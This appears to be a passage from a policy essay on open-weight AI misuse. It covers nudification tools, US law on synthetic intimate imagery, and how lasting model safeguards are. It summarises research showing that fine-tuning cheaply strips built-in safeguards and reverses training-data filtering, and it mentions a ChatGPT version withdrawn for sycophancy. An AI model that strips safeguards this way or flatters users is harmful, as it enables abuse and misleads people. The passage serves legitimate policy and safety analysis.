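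If the authorities are mainly worried about a single catastrophe caused by a skilled and patient person, blocking the three tools may not reduce the danger at all. The 90% figure describes where typical users go and is little help in predicting what this person would do, since they may use a private copy of a model or build a new tool. Blocking the tools would still help against someone who wanted to cause a disaster but needed a ready-made tool.

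We can compare the block with a safeguard built into a model. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would be as bad as 100 million of the minor harms. The expected harm is then equivalent to a million minor harms a year. A safeguard that lowered the chance to 0.9% would prevent the equivalent of 100,000 minor harms a year.

| Measure | Minor harms prevented per year | Expected catastrophic harm prevented, in minor harms | Total |
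|---|---|---|---|
| Block the three tools | 54,000 | 0 | 54,000 |
| Build in the safeguard | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The safeguard does more good here, but that result depends on the invented numbers. The two measures would do equal good if the catastrophe were as bad as 54 million minor harms, and the block would do more good if the catastrophe were less bad than that. Reasonable people can disagree about how likely such an event is, how bad it would be, and how much a safeguard would help. We can't settle these questions by knowing the three tools' share of misuse, so concentration is a much better guide to common abuse than to rare, extreme harm.

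Developers' choice of training data probably matters more for synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is both severe and fairly common, than for nudification sites. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. The Internet Watch Foundation found that offenders prefer to run such models on their own computers, where closing a website has no effect.

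### Which parts of the system the law reaches

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* sorts the technologies behind synthetic intimate imagery into 11 categories and matches US laws about such images to the categories they regulate. The table also includes examples, taken from earlier sections, of other kinds of pressure.

| Role | Technology | US laws aimed at it | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
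| Creation | Training datasets | None | Developers' own filtering |
| Creation | Generative models | Tennessee, Arkansas, Texas | Developers' own safeguards |
| Creation | Interfaces, including nudification services | Tennessee, Arkansas, Texas, Minnesota | Lawsuits against operators |
| Distribution | Social media and other sites that show the images | Take It Down Act, California, New York | Platforms' own rules |
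| Discovery | Deepfake communities | None | Reddit's bans |
| Discovery | Search engines | None | Letter from 47 attorneys general |
| Discovery | Advertising platforms | None | Meta's ban on nudification ads |
| Discovery | App stores | None | Reports by a watchdog group |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms | None | Civitai's ban on models of real people |
| Infrastructure | Hosting and other service providers | None | One provider's withdrawal from MrDeepFakes |
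| Monetization | Payment firms | None | Letter from 47 attorneys general |

These laws cover only three of the 11 categories. For the other eight, American authorities must rely on more general laws or on companies' willingness to act.

No law in the table covers training data, where the most durable safeguards begin. A requirement to filter that data would not fully solve the problem, since research cited in the map found that image models could still produce child sexual abuse material after filtering.

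*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* found no study of which models power which nudification services. If most services depend on the next release from one or two developers, safeguards in that release could affect hundreds of sites. Those safeguards would matter much less if operators were content with older models or could easily switch to another developer's.

### Do built-in safeguards last?

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a separate filter that checks its inputs or outputs, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the model itself. Developers either keep dangerous material out of the training data or alter the model after training.

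Safeguards added to a finished model have worked poorly. Casper and colleagues found that a few dozen steps of further training usually undid them, and the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them. Filtering the training data lasts longer: in a 2025 experiment with a mid-sized language model, undoing the filter's effects took up to 10,000 steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes that model as ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after training.

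Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter in that experiment would cost less than $100 in computing, even though it was ten times as resistant to further training. Their own study, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for others. Further training restored the lost ability for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. The largest model needed roughly three to six times as much computing as the next largest, so the safeguard became stronger with size, but from a very low starting point.

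Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering can be effective for a whole field of science, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering may be hard to use against cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the most encouraging recent result in *DETER*. They trained language models on filtered text and regularly added a training step that made the models worse at medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. To recover, their largest model needed about 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone, and their smallest needed three times as much. However, the largest had only about a billion parameters, and leading open models are hundreds of times larger. Recovery also took only about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a ten-thousandth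 of the model's training text. The method could become important if its advantage keeps growing with model size, but nobody has shown that it does.

At these prices, the main obstacles are skill and suitable data, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be. One capable person can also alter a model and post it for everyone else to use. Built-in safeguards are therefore more useful when hosting sites also remove altered copies, because more people then have to alter the model themselves.

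Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data leaves a gap even if nobody undoes the filtering, because the model can still use information it is given later. Casper and colleagues describe a model with little knowledge of biological threats that could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Such a model might be worse at finding the right documents, as most laypeople are, but the researchers knew of no direct test of this in large models.

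### Deciding before the weights are public

A developer can withdraw a model it runs itself, as OpenAI did with an April 2025 version of ChatGPT that was too eager to please. The developer loses that control once it publishes the model's weights.

Developers can release a model in stages to learn more before giving up that control. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example. Its developer, Z.AI, first let vetted security partners test it, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. The staged release also didn't prevent the model from being able to write the Firefox attacks. At best it gave defenders a head start, which helps only if they use it to fix their software.

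Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks, including outside audits, for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter checks for open models well below that level. This seems a sensible compromise because it would leave most open models alone. The checks should test what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

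The decision to release a model matters most when no public model can yet enable the harm in question. Public models have been capable of nudification for years, so acting on services, hosting sites and payment firms will probably achieve more than restricting the next image model. For the most damaging cyberattacks, open models still seem to be several months behind the best closed ones, so developers' release decisions may make a difference.
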